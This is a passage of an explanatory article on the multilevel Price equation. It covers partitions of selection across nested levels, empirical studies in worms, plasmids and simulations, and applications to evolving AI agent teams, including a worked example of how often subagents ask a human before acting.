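The terms give the effects of a member's own trait, of its subgroup and of its group. Suppose that isolating the subgroups in the sixteen-organism population would give every member of group A three more offspring and leave group B unchanged. The group term is then −0.375. The other two terms depend on how members do alone:

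| Offspring of a solitary organism | Own trait | Subgroup | Group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator 1, defector 2 | −0.25 | +0.5 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Cooperator 2, defector 2 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

The first row matches contextual analysis. The second would apply if a cooperator bore a cost only when it had neighbors to help. Fitness values in the intact population would be identical in both cases. Without measurements of the isolated subgroups, the analyst would know only the sum of the subgroup and group terms. Leaving out a level merges neighboring terms in much the same way.

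The method is limited mainly in practice, because it needs an environment in which a solitary member's fitness is meaningful. A unicellular relative gives a reasonable guide to a cell from a small algal colony, but a liver cell has no obvious equivalent. A member may also behave differently once removed from its group, which would make its solitary performance a poor guide to what it contributed there.

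### Separating the trait instead of the fitness

Bourrat's article in *Philosophy, Theory, and Practice in Biology* begins with an older philosophical problem. A group consists entirely of its members, so its properties cannot change unless something about the members changes. If selection on members already explains everything, selection on groups seems redundant. Okasha answers that a group's fitness depends on some properties of its members, but not necessarily on their fitness.

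Bourrat rejects this answer for groups of limited size. In the long run, such groups can produce many members only by producing many groups. Otherwise altruists could take over a population of individuals while the groups they lived in died out, which is absurd. He allows a possible exception for species, which have no fixed limit on their number of members.

Even so, Bourrat thinks that levels can be independent in a weaker sense. His test for this is whether changing one member's trait or number of offspring also changes the strength of selection at the higher level. In one example, the two members of one group have traits of 1 and 2, the two members of another have traits of 2 and 3, and each member has as many offspring as its trait value. Bourrat then changes the trait of one member in the second group from 2 to 1 but keeps its two offspring. The slope of group fitness on group trait,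 with fitness relative to the population average, rises from 0.5 to 1, so the Price equation fails the test. Contextual analysis and the neighbor approach also fail it in similar examples.

His alternative splits each member's trait into α, the value it would have in isolation, and γ, the difference that living in the group makes. With relative fitness ω and perfect transmission, the equation becomes

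Δz̄ = Cov(ω, α) + Cov(ω, γ)

The α term is selection at the level of members, and the γ term is selection at the level of groups. Bourrat gives the woodlouse, which loses less water in a cluster than alone, as a possible example. Its own resistance to drying out would belong to α and the benefit of clustering to γ. In the numerical example, with the isolated values he assigns, the same change to one member lowers the slope on α from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves the slope on γ at 1.

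The new equation passes the test almost by design, because the slope on γ uses only γ and fitness, and the intervention changes neither. The test also puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because it changes a trait while holding fitness fixed. If a member's number of offspring really equals its own trait plus its group's average, changing a trait also changes the number of offspring of everyone in that group, and both slopes in absolute fitness stay the same. Contextual analysis would therefore pass a test that included these changes in fitness.

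Bourrat also tried splitting fitness instead of the trait, which is close to Shelton and Michod's method. This version fails his test because changing one member's number of offspring changes the population average, and therefore everyone's relative fitness. He takes this as support for studying traits, which come earlier than fitness in the chain of causes. Both versions still require measurements in isolation.

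### Whether the equation needs a model

Van Veelen and other critics raise a more basic objection than the dispute over which terms to use. They argue that an equation true of any data cannot explain anything without a model of how the data arose. According to Frank's 2012 paper, Nowak and Highfield make the same charge in a popular book. They say that arguments built on the Price equation instead of a model "hang in the air like a tantalizing mirage," and that the equation can fool people into thinking they have modeled a system.

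The example of the sixteen organisms gives this objection some support. Suppose the same organisms go through a new trial in which subgroup A1 shares a group with B2, and A2 shares one with B1. If the regression formula describes real causes, members of A1 now have 3.5 offspring each, members of B2 have 0.5, and cooperators rise from 50 to 62.5 percent of the population. If the fitness differences instead came from something the organisms carry with them, such as their age, each organism has as many offspring as before, and cooperators fall to 43.75 percent. The Price terms from the original trial are the same under both hypotheses, so predicting the result of the new trial requires a causal model.

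Frank replies that the critics confuse abstract theory with models of particular cases. Much of mathematics consists of writing one thing in two equivalent ways, which is useful when it makes further work easier or reveals a hidden relationship. He compares the Price equation to the analysis of variance, which splits a total variance into parts. He also sees a benefit in what the equation ignores. Very different combinations of traits and frequency changes can produce the same amount of selection, and Frank considers finding out which differences do not matter to be among the deepest kinds of scientific insight.

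Frank adds that a theorist can use the equation to deduce the next generation from assumed fitness values, while a field biologist can use it to work back to the fitness values from two observed generations and the links between them. In reply to the complaint that the equation cannot follow evolution over many generations, he argues that ordinary genetic models can do so only because they start with more assumptions, and that the Price equation does equally well given the same assumptions. He grants that other methods are often better for calculating complicated dynamics.

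On this defense, any causal claim must still come from the added assumptions. Frank's later work fits this reading. In the abstract of *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (Frank 2013), he says that a total effect can always be separated into different component causes, and that rival schemes reflect different goals and interests.

### Formal equivalence and causal claims

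A similar question divides supporters of group selection and kin selection. Kin selection explains social behavior by its effects on the actor and on relatives that share the actor's genes. Lehtonen's *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* treats the Price equation as a basis for both theories. Under suitable assumptions, biologists can translate a model of one kind into the other, and some conclude that the two are the same theory in different words.

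*Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviews 94 studies of group and multilevel selection to see what their authors think of such translations. Of the 68 studies that discussed equivalence in any depth, 12 affirmed it without reservation, three rejected it, and 53 took qualified positions. In 39 of those 53, the authors said equivalence depended on the case or the formulation. In the other 14, they accepted the mathematical equivalence but thought the models explained different things.

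Martins and Nomura distinguish three claims that are often treated as one: that two models are mathematically equivalent, that they predict the same observations, and that they describe the same causes. One kind of equivalence does not guarantee another. For example, simple arithmetic converts between the Price and contextual terms for the sixteen organisms, but the two sets of terms describe different causes.

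They also distinguish where selection acts from which units have adaptations. Selection among groups could favor a trait without making the groups themselves look designed for anything. Any causal argument from a group-level term therefore needs a further step, even after the analyst has ruled out by-products.

In the review, 15 of the 27 studies focused on adaptation, which kin selection theorists mostly want to explain, used these decompositions mainly to identify causes rather than as mere accounting. So did 20 of the 33 studies focused on evolutionary change. According to Martins and Nomura, a Price term can have a causal meaning in either tradition, provided its assumptions match the process that produced the data.

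The counts are only a rough guide to opinion in the field. The search required the word "model" or a variant in the title or keywords, and left out most books, including some of the main works in this debate. One person classified all 94 studies, with no independent check.

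## Studies that have measured selection at several nested levels

Few real populations have the complete records that the nested Price equation requires. Researchers have obtained such records through breeding experiments, genetic engineering and computer simulations, more often for two levels of selection than for three.

### Species, lineages and change within lineages

Collins and Gardner (2009), in *Integrating physiological, ecological and evolutionary change*, used the Price equation to divide a community's response to a changing environment into physiological, evolutionary and ecological parts. These parts add up to the total response, although they may occur at different speeds and biologists usually study them separately. The two worked examples are the emergence of toxin resistance in microbial communities and carbon uptake by marine phytoplankton (drifting photosynthetic organisms)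 in water rich in carbon dioxide.

These parts match the terms of a nested equation in which species are the groups and genetic lineages are their members. Ecological change is selection among species, as some become more common and others rarer. Evolutionary change is selection among lineages of the same species. Physiological change happens within a lineage, for example when every cell takes up more carbon because more is available, so it is the transmission term. The equation therefore has three parts but only two levels of selection.

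Suppose a community of algae has two species, A and B, each with two lineages, and carbon dioxide then rises:

| Lineage | Share before | Uptake before | Share after | Uptake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30% | 10 | 30% | 11 |
| A2 | 30% | 6 | 10% | 7 |
| B1 | 20% | 4 | 30% | 5 |
| B2 | 20% | 2 | 30% | 3 |

Average uptake rises only from 6.0 to 6.4 because changes at different levels partly cancel. Species A, with an average uptake of 8, falls by 20 percentage points to 40 percent of the community, and species B, with an average of 3, replaces it. This lowers the overall average by 1.0. Within species A, the shift toward lineage A1 raises the species average by 1, which adds 0.4 to the community average. Changes within lineages add another 1.0. A biologist who could identify species but not lineages would find a change of 1.4 within species and might attribute all of it to physiology.

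A lineage's fitness relative to the average is its final share divided by its initial share, so this calculation doesn't require counting births. Govaert (2018), in *Eco-evolutionary partitioning metrics*, describes a Price equation of this kind for a single asexual population, where the two measurements may be many generations apart.

The drawback is that the transmission term mixes the effects of new mutations with those of plasticity, the ability of one genotype to develop differently in different environments. Biologists can separate the two by raising different genotypes under the same conditions. For wild animals, they can instead use pedigrees, which usually come from long-term studies of individually marked animals. Govaert cites a study of red squirrels by Réale and colleagues in which plasticity accounted for 62 percent of the change in the date of giving birth.

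Collins and Gardner found that their approach could rule out some explanations of how a community had changed, and could show where data were missing. For example, if selection among species contributes almost nothing, one species replacing another cannot explain the change. Govaert (2022), in *Quantifying eco-evolutionary contributions to trait divergence*, notes that researchers have mostly applied such methods to change over time. Fox and Kerr's comparison of two sites is an exception.

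### Selfish mitochondria in worms

Mitochondria have their own DNA, and one cell can contain several versions of it. In *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020) studied a mutant version in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The mutant has a deletion spanning four protein-coding genes and seven transfer RNA genes. It spreads within worms, but worms that carry it develop more slowly and are less fertile. The trait here is the mutant's share of mitochondrial DNA.

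Gitschlag and colleagues measured selection inside worms and between worms in separate experiments. In the first, they kept 30 parents and their offspring apart so that worms with less of the mutant could not outbreed the rest. They measured the mutant's share in each parent and then in a pooled sample of three of its offspring at each of three stages of development. The share was lower in embryos than in their parents, but it rose as the offspring grew, and on average it was higher in adult offspring than in their parents. The gain was smaller when the parent already had a high share.

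In the second experiment, Gitschlag and colleagues put carriers and normal worms on the same plates and followed eight of these mixed populations for ten generations. The proportion of carriers fell in all eight. The mutant's share of all mitochondrial DNA also fell, but it stayed near 60 percent in populations of carriers alone. To remove the effect of selection inside worms, they expressed the share in each mixed population relative to the average share in the carrier-only populations.

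This correction may remove too much. Carriers differ in how much of the mutant they have, so selection can act among them too. The mutant became more common inside worms in the first experiment but stayed at a steady frequency in the carrier-only populations, perhaps because carriers with less of it left more offspring there. If so, the corrected figure measures only selection between carriers and normal worms.

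The two experiments also do not measure the two terms of a single Price equation, because the first weights every parent equally, however many offspring it has. If carriers with less of the mutant have more offspring, equal weighting understates selection inside worms, because the mutant gains most in those carriers.

Selection in this system can act on at least four levels: among DNA molecules in one mitochondrion, among mitochondria in one cell, among cells in one worm and among worms. Gitschlag and colleagues treated everything inside the worm as a single level. Mitochondria fuse and divide, so they are not separate units. Most of an adult worm's mitochondria are also in its germline, where developing eggs share a continuous cytoplasm until the last stages of maturation. The result for selection inside worms is therefore the sum of the effects at the three lower levels.

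The experiments showed that food affects selection within worms differently from selection between them. When Gitschlag and colleagues diluted the worms' bacterial food 100-fold, the mutant's share within worms no longer rose during development. Scarce food strengthened selection against worms carrying the mutant, but only when the worms lacked DAF-16, a protein that helps them cope with stress.

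### Plasmids inside bacteria

Plasmids are DNA molecules that replicate inside bacteria separately from the chromosome. Two versions of a plasmid in the same cell compete to be copied, while the cells compete with one another. Rossine, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) say in *Intracellular competition shapes plasmid population dynamics* that experiments on such conflicts lag behind theory because fitness is hard to track at several levels at once.

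The researchers first joined the two plasmid versions into one molecule, so that every cell had equal numbers of each. Then they activated an enzyme that split the pairs. After an hour and a half, about 96 percent of the plasmids were separate and could compete.

Some of the cells grew in a "mother machine," a device with narrow trenches in which the cell at the closed end stays in place each time it divides, however fast its neighbors grow. Competition between cells therefore cannot affect which plasmid version takes over inside that cell. How often each version takes over measures its fitness within cells.

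Even two plasmids that differed in little more than a fluorescent marker had measurably different success within cells. More generally, plasmids with less active genes had an advantage within cells. This creates a conflict between selection within cells and selection between cells when the active gene benefits the cell, as an antibiotic resistance gene can.

Competition within cells is temporary because each division distributes the plasmids at random, eventually producing cells with only one version. The mixture had a half-life of about 16 hours, or 22 cell divisions. As it disappears, the within-cell variance in the Price equation shrinks toward zero, and so does selection within cells. An experimenter who took the first sample after several hundred divisions would find selection only between cells, even if competition within them had determined which plasmids survived.

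### Colonies that form by themselves

Many populations have no units as clearly bounded as worms or bacterial cells. Hermsen (2022), in *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, simulated a population in which groups form without a rule that creates them. Individuals move at random, die at a constant rate and reproduce asexually. The trait is an individual's level of altruism, and an individual with a value of 0.05 gives up 5 percent of its reproduction rate. Altruism helps others within a distance of about one unit, and competition for resources extends to about four.

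The simulation starts without altruism. As mutations introduce it, individuals gather into dense colonies about 8.4 units apart. Less altruistic mutants then spread within a colony until it dies out, and a nearby colony grows and splits in two to fill the gap. More altruistic colonies live longer and split more often.

Hermsen used software to follow the colonies in a one-dimensional version of the model and detect each time one died or split. Selection on altruism was negative within colonies and positive among them, and the average level of altruism settled where the two balanced. The study covers only two levels, but it recorded both the number of individuals in each colony and the number of daughter colonies, so its data would support either meaning of group fitness.

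Doekes and Hermsen (2024), in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, found evidence besides the covariances that colonies matter. Altruism evolved only with settings that allowed colonies to form, and it failed to evolve in a population whose members moved to random positions at every step.

### Selection at every distance

Doekes and Hermsen also reanalyzed the two-dimensional version of this model without dividing the population into colonies. They imagined a circle of radius r around every point in space and calculated the covariance between trait and relative fitness inside each circle. The average of these covariances, weighted by the number of individuals in each circle, is local selection. The covariance between the circles' average traits and average fitnesses is interlocal selection, and the two add up to total selection:

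S = S_local(r) + S_interlocal(r)

The circles overlap, so an individual belongs to many of them. The total is still exact because the centers of the circles containing an individual cover the same area for every individual, which gives each one the same weight. Very small circles contain at most one individual, so local selection is zero. As the circles grow, local selection approaches the total, and the difference in local selection between two slightly different radii gives the contribution of that distance.

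During the first 3,200 generations, total selection favored altruism. Local selection opposed it in circles with a radius of up to about four units, but selection among those circles was stronger. Only distances below about half a unit contributed to selection against altruism. Individuals that close together receive nearly the same help, so the altruists among them do worse because they give up more to help. At larger distances, even within one colony, individuals near altruists receive more help than others, which favors altruism. Distances beyond the spacing of the colonies contributed almost nothing.

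The earlier two-level analysis combined the negative and positive contributions inside colonies into one negative term, which is the same problem as leaving out a level. Using two radii, such as 0.5 and 8.4, would give three selection terms: negative for the shortest distances, positive for intermediate distances and near zero for the longest.

That comes close to a three-level result, but the circles do not form a nested hierarchy, because a small circle can lie inside many large ones. The middle term is also the difference between two averages rather than a covariance among subgroups of the same group.

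The second example in Doekes and Hermsen is an infection that spreads between neighboring hosts on a grid, and the trait is the pathogen's transmissibility. Highly transmissible strains outcompete others locally but then run out of new hosts nearby. Over the first 500 generations of a run that began with low transmissibility, total selection favored higher transmissibility. Only selection at distances below about five grid points contributed to this, and selection at larger distances favored lower transmissibility. When uninfected hosts reproduced more slowly, the infection formed larger patches, and the distance at which selection changed direction grew in proportion. These patches keep changing in shape and position, so there are no stable groups for a nested equation.

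Researchers could apply the method to real organisms if they recorded each one's position, trait and fitness. Doekes and Hermsen warn that precise estimates require large samples, especially when selection is weak, and leave open whether field studies can provide them. A simpler check is to compare sampling sites. If average trait and average fitness are unrelated across sites, selection within sites should be representative of selection in the whole population.

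### Molecules with recorded parents

A simulation can also record every parent. In *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level*, Markovitch, Witkowski and Virgo (2018) simulated clusters of lipids (fatty molecules) as a model of chemistry before life. The model has 100 kinds of molecule, and those in a cluster attract others from the surroundings at rates set by a table of random numbers. When a cluster reaches 100 molecules, it splits into two clusters of 50, and another cluster, picked at random, disappears.

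Molecules do not reproduce, so Markovitch and colleagues defined a new molecule's parent as the molecule that draws it into the cluster. They counted a molecule that persists from one split to the next as its own descendant.

The trait value is 1 for the kinds of molecule typical of one stable composition that emerged in the simulations and 0 for all others. Offspring can differ from their parents because a molecule can recruit one of a different kind.

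Markovitch and colleagues calculated the terms of the two-level Price equation from each split to the next and averaged them over whole simulations. They concluded that cooperation among molecules led to selection in favor of certain clusters. The stable composition made up about 70 percent of clusters in a population of three and about 85 percent in populations of ten or more.

They tested only one random table of attraction rates, and they defined the trait after learning which composition would emerge. They present the result as a demonstration and do not claim it holds for other chemistries. If the clusters were spread across several pools that could grow or shrink, the same records would be enough to measure selection at a third level.

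### Which levels biologists study

Marín, Clark and colleagues, in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, searched for studies published through 2024 and found 2,950 articles. They removed those that were on unrelated subjects or had no new data, which left 414. They then excluded 166 that described selection above the individual only as a possible explanation. A second search added 32 articles, for a total of 280, of which 180 were laboratory experiments and 100 were studies in natural settings.

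| Main level studied | Studies |
|---|---|
| Local groups of organisms | 198 |
| Colonies, mostly of social insects | 31 |
| Clusters of microbes or algae | 24 |
| Communities of several species | 13 |
| Cells | 4 |
| Genetic elements | 3 |
| Clones or modules of algae and seagrass | 3 |
| Nuclei in fungi | 2 |
| Species | 2 |

About 90 percent of the studies concern organisms and the groups they form. Marín and colleagues suggest that most biologists focus on organisms and that these levels are the most practical to study. The table classifies each study by its main level, so it does not show how many measured two levels and how many measured three.

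The 280 studies show that biologists can measure selection above the individual, but they don't show how common it is in nature. Marín and colleagues expect a bias toward publishing positive results, and their exclusion of tentative studies may add to it. They use "support" to mean only that a study explicitly measured levels of selection, and some of the 280 found that group properties did not matter.

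In many of the laboratory studies, the researchers chose which groups would reproduce. These experiments have repeatedly produced rapid change. In one, yeast clusters became about 20,000 times larger over 600 rounds of selection. The results are good evidence that populations can respond to selection among groups, but they do not show how strong that selection would be in nature, because the researchers set the groups' fitness by deciding which ones reproduced.

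Twenty-five of the field studies used contextual analysis to compare selection on individuals with selection on their groups. Marín and colleagues could extract the regression slopes from 19 of them. Selection at the two levels acted in the same direction in some studies and in opposite directions in others. The review's abstract describes the strength of selection as comparable across levels, but its discussion lists ten studies in which selection was stronger on individuals.

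Thirty of the 280 studies concern humans. Nineteen of these are psychological experiments and ten examine cultural selection outside the laboratory. One applies contextual analysis to 55 years of Utah records on men and women with several spouses.

### Data for a third level

Researchers have found several substitutes for a complete pedigree:

| Work | Units | Source of information about descent | Measure of fitness |
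|---|---|---|---|
| Govaert | Lineages in a population | Genetic identity at two dates | Change in a lineage's share |
| Gitschlag and colleagues | Mitochondrial DNA and worms | Separate families and mixed populations | Change in the mutant's share or the proportion of carriers |
| Rossine and colleagues | Plasmids and cells | Cells held in place | How often a version takes over |
| Hermsen | Individuals and colonies | Automatic tracking of colonies | Births and deaths |
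| Doekes and Hermsen | Individuals in circles of any size | Simulation records with positions | Offspring, plus one for survival |
| Markovitch and colleagues | Molecules and clusters | Recorded recruiter of each molecule | Molecules recruited, plus one for persistence |

A third level makes each approach harder. The first problem is finding units that stay distinct for long enough. Mitochondria fuse, for example, and patches of infection change shape.

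Adding a higher level of selection to the worm experiment would be easier than adding a lower one. If each plate contributed worms to a common pool in proportion to its final population, as the bacterial cultures did in the experiment by Chuang et al., plates would become units of selection. The researchers would then have to separate growth caused by the mix of worms on a plate from growth caused by differences in food or temperature.

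Each higher level also has fewer units. If a population of 1,000 consists of ten groups, each with ten subgroups of ten members, the covariance among groups depends on only ten pairs of averages. It describes those ten groups exactly, but the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Smaller correlations could easily matter in evolution, but detecting them would take more groups and so thousands more members.

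The levels may also change at different speeds. Competition between plasmids in the same cell fades over dozens of divisions, while colonies in Hermsen's one-dimensional model can last for thousands of generations. A study long enough to observe the birth and death of the largest units must also sample the smallest ones often enough to detect selection among them.

Experiments that isolate levels do not require one complete record, but they do need a separate treatment for each level. With three levels, the researcher would have to measure selection at each level while preventing it at the other two, then check that the isolated effects still add up when selection acts at all three levels together.

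Economic records can make it easier to follow selection at three levels, with plants grouped into firms and firms into industries. If the trait is output per worker and each plant is weighted by its share of employment, a firm's output per worker is the weighted average of its plants' values, as the nested equation requires. A plant's fitness is its final employment divided by its initial employment. A surviving plant counts as its own descendant, so the analyst needs no pedigree.

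The three selection terms measure how much employment shifts toward more productive industries, toward more productive firms within an industry, and toward more productive plants within a firm. The transmission term measures changes in output per worker within plants.

Most of the difficulties here are in classification. New plants have no ancestors, so they require the extra term for newcomers. A plant sold during the period counts toward its original owner, just as a migrant counts toward its parents' group. A firm with plants in two industries breaks the nesting unless the analyst treats its operations in each industry as a separate firm. An analyst also cannot tell from employment records why a firm's most productive plant grew. It may have won more customers, or managers may have moved workers there for an unrelated reason.

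## Subagents, agents, teams and products in AI systems

Companies that build AI products keep release histories, which could serve the same purpose as employment records for plants and firms. Many of these products consist of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task, operate tools such as a web browser or code editor, and act on the results. An agent can hand parts of its work to subagents, and several agents can form a team. A product with several teams has four nested levels.

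| Level | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product | Software that manages a customer's databases |
| 2 | Team | The agents that move data to a new server |
| 3 | Agent | The agent that plans and carries out the move |
| 4 | Subagent | A helper that deletes the old copies |

### Parents and descendants in a release history

At the lowest level, the most convenient unit is a placement, meaning one subagent's configuration in one position. A configuration consists of a language model, its instructions (the prompt) and the tools it can use. If the interval runs from one release to the next, a subagent's descendants are the placements in the new release whose configurations came from its own. A subagent has a fitness of zero if the engineers drop it, and three if they keep it and also use it as the template for two new placements.

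In the nested equation, the fitness of an agent, team or product must be the average fitness of its subagents. If a product starts with eight subagents and they have 22 descendants in the next release, its fitness is 2.75, regardless of its revenue. The number of new products that a product gives rise to is the second meaning of group fitness, which does not fit the nested equation.

A company may also start a thousand identical copies of a subagent when traffic is high and shut them down the same night. Counting these copies as descendants would treat daily changes in traffic as evolution, so the count should cover the configurations in a release, not the processes that run them. Version-control software, which records every change to a program's files, can often help trace how configurations descend from one another.

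### Population-based training

Researchers were copying and selecting learning systems before agents built on language models became common. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train many neural networks at once. Each worker trains its own network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps to improve a score. The workers start with different hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the learning rate (the size of each step). From time to time, each worker compares its performance with the others'. A weak worker replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better worker, changes the hyperparameters slightly and resumes training.

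In a Price equation for one round of copying, a worker has a fitness of two if one other worker copies it, because both then hold its state. The worker that discards its own state to make the copy has a fitness of zero. Suppose four workers have learning rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last performs best and the first worst. The first copies the last and then raises the copied rate to 0.12. The average rate falls from 0.25 to 0.18. Selection contributes −0.075 to this change, and the adjustment after copying contributes +0.005.

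If the trait is a property of the trained network, such as its accuracy, the improvement from gradient descent also enters the transmission term. Frank cites cloning strong agents over weak ones as an example of multilevel learning, because the clones inherit what the originals have learned.

The score used to select which workers are copied can also differ from the one that gradient descent improves, as Jaderberg and colleagues explain. In their translation experiments, copying favored workers whose translations scored well on a standard quality measure, which gradient descent does not optimize directly.

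*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes a weakness of population based training. The method copies whichever networks perform best at the moment, but good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it. This greedy copying can therefore produce worse networks in the end. A negative selection term for the learning rate over a short interval shows only that low rates had an immediate advantage.

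In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used population-based training to select at two levels. They trained 50 agents, which played in groups of five. In one of their games, players earn points by collecting apples, but apples grow only if some players leave the field to clean a polluted water source, which earns no points. Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its actions, and a reward network, which adds an internal reward to the points it earns.

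In one version, all five players in an episode share a reward network. Policy networks evolve according to individual players' points, while reward networks evolve according to the total for all five. Wang and colleagues treat policy networks as the lower-level units and reward networks as the higher-level ones. They report that this arrangement resolves difficult social dilemmas without anyone designing the players' motives by hand.

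A nested Price equation would not fit this system. A policy network can play under a different reward network in each episode, so it has no permanent group. A reward network is also a separate object, not an average of the policy networks that use it. An analyst would need a separate Price equation for each population.

### Copying and revising whole teams

Recent systems apply similar methods to agents built on language models. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) surveys these systems and sorts them by whether they evolve individual agents, the structures connecting those agents, or entire designs.

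Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, evolve entire designs. Each configuration specifies a team's agents and the communication paths between them, and every agent has its own language model, prompt and tools. For each new task, a language model picks several configurations from a pool and adapts them to the task. It then creates new ones in two ways:

- Mutation changes one kind of component in a single configuration, such as its prompts or its communication paths.
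- Crossover takes the communication paths from one parent and combines agents' prompts, models and tools from both.

A language model scores each configuration's work, and the system subtracts a penalty for the computing resources and time used. The scoring does not require known correct answers. The configuration with the highest score handles the task and joins the pool.

The method solved 58.7 percent of a set of difficult reasoning problems. The best result for EvoAgent, an earlier method that evolves individual agents, was 48.2 percent.

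These rules largely determine where selection can occur. If a mutation keeps the same agents, the whole team gains one descendant, so all its agents have equal fitness and selection within the team is zero. With crossover, agents from the same team can have different numbers of descendants.

Suppose two teams each have one agent that asks a human before acting and one that does not. Crossover forms a third team from copies of the two asking agents, and both parent teams stay in the pool. Each original asking agent then has a fitness of two, and each of the other original agents has a fitness of one. Selection is 0.25 within teams and zero between them, and asking agents increase from two of four agents to four of six. If an agent in the new team takes its prompt from one parent and its tools from another, the analyst can credit each parent with half a descendant.

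In the procedure that Hu and colleagues describe, configurations join the pool but none leave it, so the pool responds more slowly as it grows. If it starts with five configurations, the first addition makes up a sixth of the pool, but the hundredth makes up less than 1 percent.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* notes that when the same language model both creates and evaluates candidates, the signal for selection comes mostly from that model. A positive selection term for a trait could then reflect the model's bias, even if the trait does not improve the work.

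The word "evolving" can also describe a process with no selection among teams. *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes fast programs for graphics processors. A supervisor agent watches a team, looks for the reason it has stopped improving, and designs the next team. On one program, the supervisor went through more than 100 team configurations. The final program ran on average 1.2 times as fast as the expert-written program in production use, and was faster on 36 of 47 workloads.

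Cao and colleagues say their method differs from evolutionary search because their method has "no population and no crossover." There is only one team at a time, so the covariance among teams is zero, however often the supervisor redesigns the team. Any change in the team's average trait comes from roles that the supervisor copies or drops, new roles without parents, and edits to the roles that remain.

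Their system also gives a clear example of imperfect transmission. The fourth team recommended a promising technique, but only in its own report. The next three teams ignored it because it was not in the shared notes. The supervisor then added an agent to combine earlier teams' findings in one document and required all later teams to read it. The ninth team built the technique into the program.

### The closest published equation

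No published study appears to have measured nested Price terms for AI agents. The closest precedent is *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), a largely conceptual paper about firms. Its equation covers organizations whose groups, such as departments, contain both humans and AI agents. It has separate terms for selection between groups, among the humans in a group, and among the AI agents in a group. Two more terms relate the fitness of humans to the performance of AI agents, and the reverse.

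The equation has no transmission term, so it leaves out the direct effects of retraining and model updates. It can also miss selection. Suppose a single department has two humans with performance 0 and fitness 1, and two AI agents with performance 1 and fitness 3. Neither type varies internally, and there is only one group, so all of Harré's terms are zero. But the next period has two humans and six AI agents, and average performance rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In an ordinary nested equation, the humans and the AI agents would be two subgroups, and the covariance between fitness and performance across them would be 0.5.

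### Selection and changes in use

Harré suggests measuring an AI agent's fitness by how often an organization uses it, how much computing power it receives or how many people adopt it. These figures can change without anyone copying an agent. Suppose a product has one agent that always asks for human approval before an irreversible action and another that never does. If each handles half of these actions, the product asks for approval for half of them. If the software starts sending 80 percent of them to the second agent, that share falls to 20 percent, although the product still has the same two agents.

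A Price equation for this change, with each agent weighted by its share of the actions, will have a negative covariance. In *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, Charlat, Ariew and colleagues (2021) warn that the equation is too permissive as a test for natural selection, because the covariance is nonzero wherever some property is associated with greater persistence, even if nothing reproduces.

They illustrate the difference with a simulation of two kinds of entity, one with an 80 percent chance of surviving each step and the other with a 40 percent chance. The less stable kind remains a sizable minority when new entities of both kinds arrive at equal rates, but it disappears when survivors reproduce to fill the gaps. Reproduction also makes cumulative change much more likely, because each improvement becomes common enough for further improvements to build on it.

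A simple test for AI products is to restore the earlier division of work between agents. If the approved share returns to its old level, only the use of the agents had changed. If engineers had meanwhile copied the second agent into new positions and deleted the first, restoring that division would not bring the share back.

Changes in use can still cause selection, because engineers may copy the agents that customers use most. Use is then a possible cause of fitness, and the analyst should record it separately from the number of descendants to be able to check whether heavily used agents leave more copies.

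### A release log with four levels

The population of sixteen cooperators and defectors can serve as an invented release log. The two groups are products A and B, the four subgroups are teams, and the members are subagents. Each team has two agents, a and b, and each agent has two subagents. The trait z is 1 for a subagent that asks a human before an irreversible action and 0 for one that does not.

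| Agent | Subagents that ask | Descendants of each subagent |
|---|---|---|
| A1a | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| A1b | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| A2a | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| A2b | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| B1a | 1 of 2 | 3 for the asker, 4 for the other |
| B1b | 1 of 2 | 3 for the asker, 4 for the other |
| B2a | 0 of 2 | 2 |
| B2b | 0 of 2 | 2 |

The terms for products and teams are −0.1875 and +0.1875, as they were for groups and subgroups. The earlier term for members, −0.125, now splits between agents and subagents.

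In team A2, one agent has both askers, so all the variation lies between agents. Agent A2a is 0.5 above the team's average trait and 0.5 below its average fitness, and A2b is the reverse, which gives a covariance of −0.25. In the other three teams, the agents have the same average trait, so the covariance is zero. Averaged over the four teams, selection among agents is −0.0625.

In team B1, each agent has one asker, so the variation lies within agents. The covariance is −0.25 within each of these two agents and zero within the other six. Selection among subagents is the average over all eight agents, which is also −0.0625.

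The four terms still sum to −0.125, and the proportion of askers falls from 8 of 16 to 14 of 32.

The split between the agent and subagent terms depends on how the engineers grouped the subagents into agents. If both askers in B1 had belonged to the same agent, with every subagent's fitness unchanged, the agent term would have been −0.125 and the subagent term zero. The slope of fitness on the trait is −1 at both levels, so the agent term could be entirely a by-product of what happens to individual subagents.

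Now suppose the company updates the language model before the release, and 7 of the 14 askers stop asking. The selection terms stay the same, but the transmission term is −7/16, or −0.4375, which is 3.5 times the net effect of selection. The total is −0.5625. Dividing by 2 gives a fall of about 0.281, which leaves 7 askers among 32 subagents.

The update accounts for seven-ninths of the proportion's fall from 50 to 22 percent, though someone who saw only the total fall might attribute it to competition between products. A company that wanted to reverse the fall should look at the new model before looking at which subagents its engineers copy.

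A model update can affect every product at once, but it appears in the lowest term of the equation. To see whether it affected one product more than another, the analyst can split the transmission term by product. Eight of the 14 askers come from product A and six from product B. If four of the seven lost askers descend from A and three from B, the products contribute −0.25 and −0.1875 to the term, and the update would have removed half the askers in each.

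### Shared templates and shared models

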